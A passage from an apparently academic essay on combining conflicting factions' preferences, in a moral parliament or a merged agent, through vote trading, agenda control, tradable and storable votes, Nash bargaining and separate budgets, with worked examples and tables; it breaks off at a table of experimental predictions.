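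No voter could have protected itself by refusing to trade. If voter 1 had refused every trade, for example, voters 2 and 3 would still have defeated X and Y, leaving voter 1 with −4. The outcome fails the sequence test because all three voters would have been better off if all six bills had passed. They could agree to return the traded votes, but they could then make the same pairwise deals again.

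Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably beneficial but that systematic trading creates the paradox. Miller (1999) mentions the US Smoot-Hawley Tariff of 1930 as a possible real case. Each member of Congress wanted protection for local industries, and the package grew until all of them might have preferred never to have started trading. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that the paradox can arise even when each bill requires unanimous consent.

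### Controlling the agenda

When majorities can cycle, whoever chooses the next proposal may be able to choose the result. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey represented options as points in a space with two or more dimensions, such as spending on several programmes, and assumed that each voter prefers points closer to her own ideal. He proved that a chain of majority votes can lead from any point in the space to any other, unless the voters' ideal points balance in a very special way.

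Dividing resources is a simpler problem than McKelvey's, but it shows how such a chain works. In the earlier example, three equal factions share 90 units, and any two of them can adopt a new division. Each faction votes for whichever division gives it more, and faction 3 sets the agenda.

| Proposal | Faction 1 | Faction 2 | Faction 3 | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
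| First vote | 45 | 45 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Second vote | 60 | 0 | 30 | 1 and 3 |
| Third vote | 0 | 1 | 89 | 2 and 3 |

Faction 3 ends up with almost everything, although it had no more votes than the others and lost the first vote. This works only if the other factions look just one step ahead, and McKelvey's theorem likewise shows only that a path exists, not that a parliament would follow it. Even so, control of the agenda is a source of power separate from seat share, so in a moral parliament credence would no longer determine how much influence a theory has. This makes the lack of an agenda-setting rule in Bostrom's proposal a more serious gap than it may look.

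Legislatures do not seem to change their decisions this often. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast argued in 1981 that legislative procedures are part of the reason. Committees control particular subjects, and rules restrict which amendments members can propose and when. A result can then last even if a majority prefers something else, because nobody allowed to propose the alternative wants to.

Procedures could stop the cycle over X and Y in more than one way. If the parliament votes on each bill separately and factions can't make deals, neither bill passes. If it votes once on both bills as a package, with no amendments, the package wins and faction 3 never gets to propose "only X". The procedure therefore decides who wins. Separate votes without deals are stable because factions can't act on how strongly they feel about each bill, so the parliament loses the benefit that vote trading was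 meant to provide.

A procedure can settle a question only if it is harder to change than the decisions it governs. If any two factions can suspend the ban on amendments, factions 1 and 3 will do so to drop Y. In an encyclopedia entry, Miller calls logrolling agreements "intrinsically unstable" because excluded legislators can always offer to remove one or two projects from the package, a change that benefits nearly everyone.

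### When the votes themselves change hands

The cycle over X and Y can occur only if faction 1 breaks its promise to faction 2. If faction 1 had handed over its vote on Y, rather than promising how to cast it, it would have had nothing to offer faction 3.

Casella and Palfrey (2019), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, study this second sort of trading. They treat votes as physical ballots, each marked with the bill it is for. A voter can end up with several ballots on one bill and none on another, and can trade away ballots received from others. A group will make a trade if every member prefers the new result to the current one. An allocation of ballots is stable if no group can make such a trade.

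Their main theorem is that voters can always reach a stable allocation through a finite number of trades that every trader wants. It holds for any number of voters and bills, any starting allocation, any separable preferences and any limits on who may trade with whom. It is easy to prove just that a stable allocation exists, since nobody can outvote a member who holds most of the ballots on every bill.

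Suppose each faction has one ballot on each of the earlier bills, X and Y. Faction 1 trades its ballot on Y for faction 2's ballot on X.

| | Ballots on X | Ballots on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Faction 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Faction 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Faction 3 | 1 | 1 |

Both bills now pass by two ballots to one. Faction 3 would still like to offer faction 1 a deal in which only X passes, but faction 1 has no ballots on Y. Only faction 2 could let Y fail, and without Y it could get at most 0, less than the 3 it gets now. Likewise, only faction 1 could let X fail, and it would also drop from 3 to at most 0. Trading therefore stops, both bills pass, and faction 3 ends with −8.

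Casella and Palfrey's proof tracks a score for each voter. They multiply the number of ballots she holds on each bill by how much she cares about that bill, and add up the results. Faction 1's score is 5 + 2 = 7 before the trade and 2 × 5 = 10 after it. In a simple exchange like this, both scores rise because each trader gives up a ballot on a bill that matters less to her for one on a bill that matters more. Scores cannot rise forever, because each bill has only three ballots. Some trades lower a trader's score, which makes the proof harder, but Casella and Palfrey show that there is always a sequence of trades in which this happens only a finite number of times.

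Some sequences of trades still return to where they started. In one of their examples, seven voters face four bills, all of which pass without trading. Voters 1 to 4 each value one bill at +2 and the other three at −1, so each ends up with −1. These four exchange ballots in two pairs so that every bill fails, which raises each of them to 0. Voters 1 and 2 then swap their ballots back, so the two bills they like pass and each gets +1. This leaves voters 3 and 4 with −2, so they swap back too, which returns everyone to the original position. The cycle is possible because each pair's exchange in the first deal was bad for that pair by itself, and was worth making only because the other pair was making a similar one.

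Casella and Palfrey identify two conditions that each guarantee vote trading will end. The first is that only pairs may trade, and they may exchange only the votes needed to change a result. Every sequence of trades then stops, but it may leave everyone worse off, as in Riker and Brams's example. The second is that every group that could gain from a trade has some chance of being the next to make one. Trading then stops with probability 1. If all the voters can also trade as a single group, no alternative to the final outcome is better for everyone, because they would all have agreed to switch to it.

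Neither method guarantees that a majority will like the result. With two bills, trading ends at the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. In Miller's five-voter case, voters 3 and 4 can answer the first trade with one of their own, after which both bills fail and trading stops. This can fail with more than three voters and more than two bills. Casella and Palfrey construct a case where all three bills would pass without trading, and a majority prefers this to any other result, but trading ends with only one bill passed. The majority cannot undo this because it no longer has the ballots.

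Experiments with people partly support the theory. Casella and Palfrey (2015), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Decentralized Matching Algorithm*, ran a laboratory experiment in which stability helped to predict who ended up with which votes, but the step-by-step model of trading did less well. In related work, they found that participants hoarded votes on the proposals they valued most, perhaps in case later trades by others went against them. The model's traders ignore this risk because they consider only what would happen if the vote took place immediately.

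### What designers could build

A merged agent's designers can choose what a promise between factions amounts to. For X and Y, the choice determines the outcome.

| Rule for deals | Result |
|---|---|
| A faction can break its promise when it votes | Neither bill passes |
| Promises bind at the vote, but any two factions can make a new deal before then | No deal lasts |
| Factions hand over their ballots | Both bills pass |

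The first row applies to a single round of voting. Factions that expect to deal with each other again might keep their promises so as not to lose future trades.

Transferable ballots would be fairly easy to build. The program could keep a ledger of who controls each vote on each bill, record every trade in it, and count the votes accordingly. The founders could inspect this code before handing over their resources, and no faction would need to trust another afterwards. A contract that lapses only if everyone who signed it agrees would have the same effect on X and Y, because faction 1 would need faction 2's permission to drop Y. The program could also choose at random among the available trades, which would satisfy the condition that makes trading stop.

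Factions could also promise one another transfers that are owed only if a vote goes a certain way. In *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency* (2023), voters make such promises, and a set of promises in equilibrium cannot be overturned. A merged agent could automatically transfer energy or computing time between its factions, if they valued these resources enough.

An ordinary majority must not be able to change such a ledger, or factions 1 and 3 could vote to take back the ballots on Y. The ledger also covers only listed bills, so votes saved for later decisions would need separate rules, as would trades that depend on which possible world turns out to be real. If the agent lets factions propose repeals, a motion to repeal X would come with new ballots, and factions 2 and 3 would both vote for it.

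These devices work better for some kinds of faction than others. Factions that exist only as steps in a procedure can do only what the ledger allows. But if a faction is a working part of the agent, it might still be able to obstruct the result after trading away its votes. The devices work least well for a person who imagines a moral parliament, because she alone enforces any trade she decides her delegates have made, and she can imagine a new session whenever she likes.

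Founders would work out the consequences of tradable votes before accepting them. Faction 3's founder could see from the rules that the other two factions will pass both bills, and would expect to lose 8. Before agreeing to merge, it would want compensation elsewhere or a veto over one of the bills.

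## Nash bargaining and separate budgets

When factions A and B split the seats 80/20 and choose among options a, b and c, they could both gain from any deal that gives option a between 34 and 71 of the 100 ballots. Proportional chances voting does not determine which of these deals they would make. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the outcome with the highest product of gains. A bargainer's gain is what it gets from the outcome minus what it would get at the disagreement point, the result if talks fail.

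The two founders could each expect 4 alone, and together they could reach outcomes worth 7 and 5, 6 and 6, or 5 and 7. The products of their gains over 4 are 3 × 1 = 3, 2 × 2 = 4 and 1 × 3 = 3, so Nash's rule, which picks the largest product, selects 6 for each.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) lists four conditions that only the Nash bargaining solution satisfies. Rescaling a bargainer's utilities doesn't change the outcome. No other feasible outcome is better for one bargainer and at least as good for the rest. Bargainers with the same utilities and the same fallback get the same amount. Removing an option the bargainers would not have chosen doesn't change the outcome.

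### Credences as exponents

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply the rule to moral uncertainty by treating theories as the bargainers and using credences as exponents. If A has a credence of 80% and B has 20%, the person should maximise

(A's gain)^0.8 × (B's gain)^0.2

over all the options and all lotteries between them. Economists call the result the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution. It drops the condition of equal treatment, so a theory with more credence gets more.

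A faction neither gains nor loses by splitting into clones. If A has 80% and divides into two identical factions with 40% each, their gains are always equal, and gain^0.4 × gain^0.4 is the same as gain^0.8. The rule of following the most probable theory lacks this property, which is why ten variants of utilitarianism lost to egoism. Nash's original rule, which has no exponents, lacks it too. With 60/40 seats and the ballot lottery as the disagreement point, it gives A about 0.71 as one faction and 0.75 as two, so A would have a reason to split before bargaining began.

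The exponents don't require a common scale for the theories. Multiplying all of B's utilities by a thousand multiplies every product by the same number, so the same outcome still has the highest product. A theory therefore can't gain influence just by scaling up its utilities.

The rule favours compromise because maximising the product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8, so a given increase counts for more when it goes to a faction that has gained little. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that, with a disagreement point of (0, 0), the rule selects option b, worth 0.7 to each faction, whenever A's credence is between 0.3 and 0.7. Without b, the rule would give a and c probabilities equal to the two credences, as the ballot lottery does.

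### Choosing the disagreement point

With 80/20 credences, the solution is a lottery that picks a with probability *t* and b otherwise. A then expects 0.7 + 0.3*t* and B expects 0.7(1 − *t*). The best *t* depends heavily on what each faction would get without a deal.

| Disagreement point | Probability of a | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.25 |

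In the first row, A gets exactly what the ballot lottery would have given it without a deal, and B gets all the benefit of cooperating. In the second row, the ballot lottery is the disagreement point, and A gets a large part of the benefit. This change has the same effect as keeping the disagreement point at (0, 0) and raising A's credence from 80% to 89%.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates for the disagreement point. One is the anti-utopia point, which gives each theory its worst score among the available options. Its weakness is that an option nobody wants can change the decision. In their example, an administrator named Abdullah is choosing among four grant applications. He divides his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

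| Grant | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the credences are equal. Without the rat experiments, the worst scores are 10 and 0, and eradicating the disease has the highest product of gains over them, 5 × 9 = 45. Adding the rat experiments lowers the worst scores to −50 and 0. The product is then 65 × 9 = 585 for eradication and 60 × 10 = 600 for cash transfers, so cash transfers win. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest avoiding this change of winner by taking the worst scores only from options that no other option improves on for every value system.

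Another candidate is the random-dictator point, the ballot lottery with every theory backing its favourite. It is not well defined when a theory has tied favourites, as Kira's No Pork delegates do. It also gives a theory less money for being cautious, and Lloyd sees no reason why it should. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* gives the example of a donor who has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. Suppose the health theory is risk-averse and values a share of the money at its square root, while the other theory values each dollar equally. The health theory then values a 60% chance of all the money the same as a guaranteed 36% of it. Because this fallback is so weak, the theory ends up with about half the money rather than 60%. (Lloyd also gives a figure of about half for the anti-utopia point, although the formula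 yields about 43%.)

The disagreement point could also be something outside the bargain, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds. But in a trolley case where a person can push one man to his death to save two, doing nothing is the option one of the theories ranks highest. That theory's delegate would have no reason to negotiate.

None of these candidate disagreement points is natural for theories that bargain only metaphorically. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose choosing whichever point makes the model's advice satisfactory. This is a reasonable way to build a model, but the model then offers little independent support for the advice.

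A bad choice of disagreement point can even bring back fanaticism. Suppose a theory with 1% credence ranks option F above option G, a theory with 99% credence ranks G above F, and the difference is 1 unit on each theory's own scale. If the disagreement point is no worse than G for the small theory but more than 99 units worse than F for the large one, the rule selects F with certainty. It favors the small theory because a breakdown would be so much worse for the large one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition for this result, but think it is unclear whether real cases meet it.

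The founders of a merged agent have a real disagreement point, the outcome each would get if bargaining failed, only until the handover. Any later bargaining inside the agent needs a fallback that the founders wrote into it.

### Threats between factions

If the outcome depends on the disagreement point, a faction may try to move it. In the 80/20 case with the ballot lottery as the fallback, suppose B can commit before the talks to choosing x instead of c if they fail and it wins the draw. Option x is worth −4 to A and 0 to B. The commitment lowers B's own fallback from 0.2 to 0, but it also lowers A's from 0.8 to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0. The disagreement point becomes (0, 0), and B's payoff from the bargain rises from 0.25 to 0.47. A can respond by threatening to choose y, an option worth 0 to A and −4 to B.

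| Who makes a threat | Disagreement point | Bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.89, 0.25 |
| Only B | 0, 0 | 0.80, 0.47 |
| Only A | 0, −3 | 1, 0 |
| Both | −0.8, −3.2 | 1, 0 |

Whatever B does, A does best by making its threat, and B then gets nothing. A's threat is stronger because A would win the draw four times in five. Neither faction carries out its threat if they reach a deal, but if talks break down by accident, both do far worse than they would have without threats.

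In 1953, Nash extended his theory to bargainers who choose their threats before negotiating. The founders of a merged agent can't simply forbid threats, as Bostrom wanted to do in his parliament, because each founder may be able to build weapons or commit itself to a ruinous policy before negotiations start. They could still protect later bargaining inside the agent by specifying in its code what happens if the factions fail to agree. For example, the fallback could be the result of each faction choosing the option it sincerely likes best.

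Such a rule has to distinguish threats from sincere preferences. A faction that really preferred x to everything else would get the same concessions from A without threatening anyone. Founders who expected this would have an incentive to change their goals before the merger so that they sincerely wanted something the others hated.

### Giving each faction a budget

Another way to settle the fallback is to give each faction its own resources. Lloyd's property rights approach treats each moral theory as the imaginary owner of a share of the person's money and time, proportional to the person's credence in that theory. Each owner can spend its share on anything the person could, and can make contracts with the others. If the owners don't agree on a contract, each spends its share as it likes. The disagreement point follows from who owns what, so the modeller doesn't have to choose it based on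 the results it produces. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) sketches a similar internal market, and he and Lloyd developed the idea further with Kaczmarek.

Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine Jane, who has 60% credence in a theory that favours deworming pills for children in distant countries and 40% in one that favours local soup kitchens. Suppose she has $10,000 to give. On each theory, a dollar given to its preferred cause is worth 5 and a dollar given to the other is worth 1.

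| Rule | Deworming | Soup kitchens | Value to first theory | Value to second theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | $10,000 | $0 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Separate budgets | $6,000 | $4,000 | 34,000 | 26,000 |

The first row assumes the two theories share a scale. In the second row, the theories have nothing to trade, because moving a dollar from one cause to the other takes 4 from one theory and gives 4 to the other. The 60/40 split doesn't depend on how cautious either theory is.

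Suppose there is also a third charity that both theories value at 4 per dollar. If all the money goes there, each theory gets 40,000, which is more than either gets from the split, so the owners would sign a contract to pool their budgets. To choose among contracts, Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's rule without exponents, since credence has already determined the budgets. In this case the rule sends all the money to the third charity. But without exponents it no longer protects against clones, so a faction could get better terms in some deals by dividing its budget between two copies of itself.

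Lloyd uses a different rule because Nash's requires every theory to evaluate risks by expected utility, and some moral theories do not. The candidates are the efficient outcomes that every theory ranks at least as high as the fallback. A candidate's score under a theory is the fraction of candidates that the theory ranks no higher than that one. The rule selects the candidate whose lowest score is highest.

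Contracts matter most when factions would otherwise spend money cancelling each other out. In another case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is torn between total utilitarianism, which favours funding a fertility initiative, and anti-natalism, which favours funding contraception. If each theory spends half the money on its preferred cause, the effects cancel and each gets a payoff of 0. Each would get a payoff of 3 if all the money went to malaria nets, so they agree to fund nets.

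With 70/30 credences, separate spending is worth 4 to the utilitarian faction and −4 to the anti-natalists, and the utilitarians would refuse to put the whole budget into malaria nets for a return of 3. Plant thinks that factions in such lopsided cases would spend their budgets separately, but both factions can do better with a partial deal. If each moves 30% of the total budget to nets, the utilitarians keep 40% for fertility and get 5.8 instead of 4, while the anti-natalists get −2.2 instead of −4.

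Theories with separate budgets can also trade over time, much as factions trade votes. In Lloyd's example, two theories each receive 50 units to spend now and 50 later, but one cares much more about spending now and the other about spending later. Each achieves a value of 750 if they spend separately, and 1,100 if each controls all the spending in the period that matters more to it. Theories can also trade the person's working hours. For example, a theory that wants the person to do climate research could buy hours from one that would rather have money to donate.

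Large donors have used a version of the budget approach. Open Philanthropy was tasked with giving away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Plant describes how its Holden Karnofsky advocated "worldview diversification", which means putting significant resources behind each worldview one finds plausible. Donors may divide their money this way without accepting the moral theory behind separate budgets. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, the worldviews differ on facts as well as values, and the stated rationale is somewhat imprecise. Plant also points out that a donor with only one moral theory might divide her money among causes because each has diminishing returns.

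### What ownership leaves to reopen

In the earlier example of three factions sharing 90 units, any two could vote to take the third's share, so no division lasted. If each faction owns 30 units and nobody can take them without its consent, two factions can rearrange only their own 60, so the division passes the coalition test. As with tradable votes, this works only if no majority can vote to change who owns what.

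Owning separate budgets also reduces the number of decisions the factions have to make together. If a new charity appears, each faction decides for itself whether to fund it, and bad news about one cause gives its supporters no claim on the other factions' budgets. Under the Nash rule, a new option can change the best compromise, and sometimes the disagreement point, so the factions would have to recalculate the whole bargain.

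Contracts bring back some of the instability. In Lloyd's example of trade over time, the theory that controls the first period has already benefited when the second begins, and would gain by keeping its later budget for itself. Lloyd assumes that the budget owners expect contracts to be strictly enforced. He would also recalculate the contracts when the person's credences or evidence change, so even the shares are provisional for a morally uncertain person.

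Founders could make the shares permanent, but this might create a different kind of resentment. If A spends its 60 units at once and B invests its 40 until they double, B will own all the remaining wealth. A would then prefer a rule that divided the agent's current wealth 60/40 again, and B would not. The settlement can last only if A cannot impose that rule.

### Choices that factions cannot divide

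Separate budgets work less well when the agent has to choose a single option. Lloyd's solution is to give each theory a chance of making the decision equal to the agent's credence in it, and to let theories trade these chances like any other property. In a trolley case, a person with 10% credence in a theory that favours pushing the man would then have a 10% chance of pushing him. Kaczmarek and colleagues report that one of them finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

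They also offer a version without randomness, where the person imagines the lottery and the bargaining, then takes the action most likely to result. This has the same defect as Bostrom's imaginary lottery. With options a, b and c and 80/20 credences, factions using the unweighted Nash rule would agree on a 52% chance of a and a 48% chance of b, worth about 0.86 to A and 0.33 to B. Taking a, the likelier option, gives A 1 and B 0.

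Other resources can be divided, but with disastrous results. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a flooded mine with 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in the other. A person has enough bricks to block only one shaft, which would save the animals in it and drown the rest. She splits her credence equally between two moral theories. On one theory, a canary's life is worth as much as a giraffe's, and on the other it is worth a quarter as much.

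| Action | Equal status | Canaries count for a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Use half the bricks on each | 0 | 0 |

If each theory used its half of the bricks on its preferred shaft, all the animals would die. An even chance of making the whole decision is worth 15 to one theory and 7.5 to the other. Both prefer to block neither shaft, so they can agree on that. They reach this solution by bargaining over the joint result, and owning the bricks doesn't help them reach it.

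The main difficulty with separate budgets is that some outcomes affect every faction, regardless of whose budget produces them. If a theory forbids deception, the agent still violates it by lying with only 40% of its time. Ownership protects a faction's budget but not the outcomes it cares about, and another faction's harmful use of its own budget can be as effective as a threat.

In one of Lloyd's examples, a theory that is only pursuing its own values gets a large concession because those values are so harmful to another theory. The two theories have equal budgets, and there is a 20% chance that each will receive another 50 units later. The second theory would spend its later money on something worth 1 per unit to itself and −16 to the first. To prevent some of this, the first theory gives all of its current budget to the second theory's preferred cause, and in return the second promises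 to redirect about half of its later money if it arrives.

Founders could reduce this problem by banning certain uses of a budget. But they would then have to negotiate a list of bans, which is the kind of shared decision that separate budgets were supposed to avoid.

### Bargaining or averaging

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare the Nash rule with a form of maximising expected choiceworthiness that also avoids assuming a common scale. This form rescales each theory's scores to have the same spread across the options, measured by the range or the variance, then takes the credence-weighted average. In the three-option case both theories already have a range of 1, so with a credence *p* in A, option a scores *p*, option b scores 0.7 and option c scores 1 − *p*. Option b wins when *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7, the same range in which the Nash rule with a disagreement point of (0, 0) selects it.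 Outside that range the rules differ. For example, when *p* is 0.8, the averaging rule chooses option a outright and B gets nothing, whereas the Nash rule gives B 0.47.

In a 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of the averaging approach. They did not count bargaining's violation of the independence axiom of expected utility theory as a defect in itself. One of their two main objections was that its recommendations depend on whether the person treats several decisions separately or together. The other concerned a donor who feels drawn to splitting her money between two causes. The Nash rule can recommend a 60/40 split, but if value is proportional to money, it rates a weighted coin toss that sends everything to one cause as equally good. They doubted that people who want to split would accept the toss, so the rule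 doesn't seem to capture what attracts them to splitting. In the version published in 2024, they instead call it an open question which approach is superior.

Plant tentatively prefers bargaining, mainly because it limits the influence of improbable theories with enormous stakes. Under bargaining, a person with 1% credence in a theory that makes preventing human extinction overwhelmingly important would give about 1% of her donations to that cause. If she maximised expected choiceworthiness without rescaling, she might give it everything. Likewise, under bargaining, someone with 10% credence in the view that the rich should give away most of what they have would give roughly 10%. These examples are stronger objections to the unscaled rule than to the rescaled version that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt favoured, although neither version would generally recommend splitting donations.

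Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that their market has a different disagreement point and, in its second version, doesn't randomise. They also propose a principle for deciding which choices to treat together. Their reply only partly answers the coin-toss objection. Under separate budgets, the donor has a reason to start from the split, because that is what happens if the factions make no deal. But if value is linear in money under each theory, then pooling the budgets and tossing the weighted coin is just as good as the split according to both theories.

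The Nash rule and separate budgets also ignore any real difference in stakes between theories. Suppose a person moves her credence from one theory to another that ranks everything the same way but makes every wrong a hundred times worse. Her advice under either approach would be the same. Lloyd accepts this because he denies that such comparisons between theories make sense. Someone who thinks they do will see this insensitivity as a serious flaw.

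A more practical concern for each founder is whether the other will sign. With an 80/20 split, B's founder would get nothing from an agent that used the rescaled average to choose among the three options. B's founder would refuse to sign if the alternative were the ballot lottery, which is worth 0.2 to it.

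## One overall settlement or a bargain for each decision

One of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main objections to bargaining was that its advice depends on how a person groups her decisions. In their example, Jenny has two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two others die, and she can give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. On the utilitarian view, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and extinction risk is a much better use of the money. On the common-sense view, killing is much worse than letting die, and helping the homeless is slightly better.

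### Jenny's two choices

The table gives the value of each combination to the utilitarian faction and the common-sense faction, in that order.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Fund homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

The choice about killing is worth 1 to the utilitarian faction and 19 to the common-sense faction. For the donation, the numbers are reversed.

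Suppose the factions apply the Nash rule to the killing alone, and each measures its gains from the option it likes less. If Jenny kills with probability *q*, the utilitarian faction gains *q* and the common-sense faction gains 19(1 − *q*). The product, 19*q*(1 − *q*), is highest when *q* is one half. The 19 doesn't affect the answer, since the Nash rule ignores the scale of each faction's utilities. The donation works the same way, so Jenny tosses a fair coin for each choice, and each faction's expected utility is 0. There is a one in four chance that she kills one person and gives to the homeless, which both factions value at −9. Both value the opposite pair of choices at 9.

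If the factions bargain over both choices together, they agree to let two die and fund extinction risk. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt get this result by using each theory's worst score among the efficient options, −10, as the disagreement point. Both factions then gain 19, and no other option or lottery gives as high a product of the two gains. Using the two coin tosses as the disagreement point would lead to the same agreement.

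The larger faction can benefit from joint bargaining too. With 90% credence in utilitarianism, separate bargains are worth 8 to the utilitarian faction and −8 to the other, while a joint bargain with the same −10 fallback still gives each faction 9. The joint bargain gives each faction 9 for any utilitarian credence between 5% and 95%.

### Small-world consistency

A small-world model covers only some of the choices an agent faces, and a grand-world model covers more of them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that the grandest model is the most fundamental but nobody could use it. A practical theory therefore has to give roughly the right advice in small worlds. Since no way of dividing life into small worlds is privileged, the advice should also stay the same across a wide variety of divisions. They call this condition small-world consistency. The Nash rule violates it, because the advice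 it gives Jenny changes when she combines two unrelated choices.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness satisfies the condition in this case if the two theories share a fixed scale. If the table's numbers are on that scale, letting two die beats killing one by an average of 9, and funding work on extinction risk beats funding the homeless by the same amount. Jenny gets the same advice whether she considers the choices separately or together.

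But this doesn't hold for every version of averaging. If Jenny rescales each theory's scores to have the same range within each choice, both choices are ties. If she rescales once across all four combinations, the combination of letting two die and funding extinction risk wins. Rescaling requires fixing the scale over a broad set of choices, which is much the same problem as deciding how broadly to bargain. Newberry and Ord also note this connection.

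Plant defends bargaining with the example of a student choosing a career and where to donate. She has 40% credence in a theory that favours AI safety and 60% in one that favours reducing poverty. If the factions bargain over her career alone, they might divide it 40/60, and she would probably succeed in neither field. If they bargain over both choices, she could specialise in one field and give more of her money to the other. Plant thinks this shows only that planning a life is complicated, even for someone with no moral doubts.

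That reply seems incomplete. Someone with no moral doubts can make unrelated choices one at a time and lose nothing. Jenny's choices are also unrelated, but bargaining over each one separately leaves both of her factions worse off than one overall settlement would.

### Narrow sessions or one omnibus session

Newberry and Ord describe the same problem as a dilemma for the moral parliament. If it meets separately for each decision, it can choose a sequence of actions that every theory ranks below another available sequence, because a theory's delegates cannot trade an early decision that hardly matters to them for a later one that does. Combining more decisions in each session reduces the problem. A single session covering a whole life would eliminate it and avoid any arbitrary choice about when the parliament should meet, but it would be too complex to offer much guidance.

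Part of the complexity is computational, since forty yes-or-no choices can combine in more than a trillion ways. Two factions, A and B, can avoid comparing all the combinations if the choices don't affect one another's value. They can rank the choices by how much each matters to A relative to B, then let A decide those at the top of the list and B the rest. But they still have to know which choices are coming, and an agent usually doesn't.

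Combining decisions can also harm a faction when the parliament has more than two factions. For example, bills X and Y both fail if the parliament votes on them separately without deals, but they pass as a package at faction 3's expense. A faction may have good reason to oppose a session that covers more decisions.

Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense to decide when to convene the parliament, for example when the moral stakes are significant and the options fairly clear. They accept that the parliament might ideally cover every decision, but think this would be very hard in practice.

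This is reasonable advice for a person who faces a few serious moral choices a year. It is less suitable for an agent that makes thousands of small decisions, because they add up. Suppose factions A and B have equal power and face 1,000 decisions. Half are worth 1 to A and 10 to B, and the other half are the reverse. If the agent tosses a coin for each decision because none seems worth a session, each faction can expect a total of 2,750. If each faction instead gets the 500 decisions it cares about more, each receives 5,000.

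The agent also needs a way to tell which decisions have significant stakes. Jenny's donation matters little on one theory and a great deal on the other, but the parliament was meant to avoid comparing stakes between theories. If any faction could call a session, a faction that considered every decision very important would always call one. Limiting the number of sessions each faction can call would force it to choose the decisions that matter most to it. Several designs between the narrow and omnibus extremes use such limits.

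### Credit between factions

In the simplest of these designs, a faction gives way now in return for a favour later. Plant applies it to a person who would prefer meat to salad but has 40% credence that eating meat is seriously wrong and 60% credence that either meal is permissible. The permissive faction could insist on meat, but it agrees to the salad because it cares little about the meal. In return, the person might do more charity work later. Plant expects the larger faction to cooperate because the smaller one controls a share of the person's future time and money, and could refuse to help when the larger faction needs it. He compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

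Credit requires a way to measure debts. The factions have no shared unit of value, so they would have to state a debt in hours, money or votes on a later decision. The faction in debt must also still be willing to honor it when it falls due. Casella (2005), in *Storable votes*, points out that if everyone knows which decision is last, a debtor will not honor a debt due then. Nobody will then lend influence just before the last decision, and the same reasoning rules out lending at every earlier decision.

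Even with perfect enforcement, letting factions trade a vote now for a vote later can leave some of them out. Casella models three voters who make two decisions and can exchange a vote on the first for a vote on the second. If two of them trade, one controls the first decision and the other controls the second, so the third has no influence on either. In every case she tried, the voters could expect to do worse by trading this way than by saving votes for their own later use.

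### Storable votes

In a storable votes scheme, a committee makes one yes-or-no decision at each meeting. Each member receives a new vote every time and can use it or save it for later, and the side that casts more votes wins. Casella designed the scheme with the European Union in mind, so that a country could have more weight when a vital interest was at stake, in exchange for less influence later.

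Jenny's factions could reach the outcome worth 9 to each if each had two votes to use across the two choices. The common-sense faction would use both its votes to prevent the killing, and the utilitarian faction would use both of its votes on the donation. Neither could do better by changing its plan alone. They would not need to promise each other anything, because the common-sense faction would have no votes left by the second choice.

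Casella proves that with two voters and at least two meetings, both can expect to do better with storable votes than with ordinary ones. The proportional gain grows with the number of meetings. Her proof assumes that preferences are independent between voters and from meeting to meeting, and that voters can't see each other's preferences or predict their own future preferences. Founders who have inspected each other's goals would not fit the assumption that preferences are hidden, and Casella leaves open what happens when voters know what their opponents want.

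Storable votes do worse than ordinary votes for committees of three or five when there are two meetings and all strengths of preference are equally likely. Everyone uses their remaining votes at the last meeting, however little they care about the decision, so someone who has saved votes can defeat a majority over something trivial. Casella's analysis suggests that storable votes do better if the committee is large enough, meets enough times, or has few members with extreme preferences.

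In *An experimental study of storable votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) tested the scheme on 182 students in groups of two, three or six. Each group made two or three decisions in a row. Students had one vote for each decision, plus two or three bonus votes to use whenever they liked. A computer assigned how much each decision was worth to each student, and students earned money when a decision went their way.

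The table gives the theoretical predictions for two decisions. A score of 0 means the result is random whenever the voters disagree, and 100 means the side with more at stake always wins.

| Voters | Ordinary votes | Storable votes, each voter acting for itself | Storable votes, best joint strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 37 | 44 |
| 3 | 85.7 | 80.4 to 85.7 | 89 |
| 6 | 80.8 | 86.5 | 88.5 |

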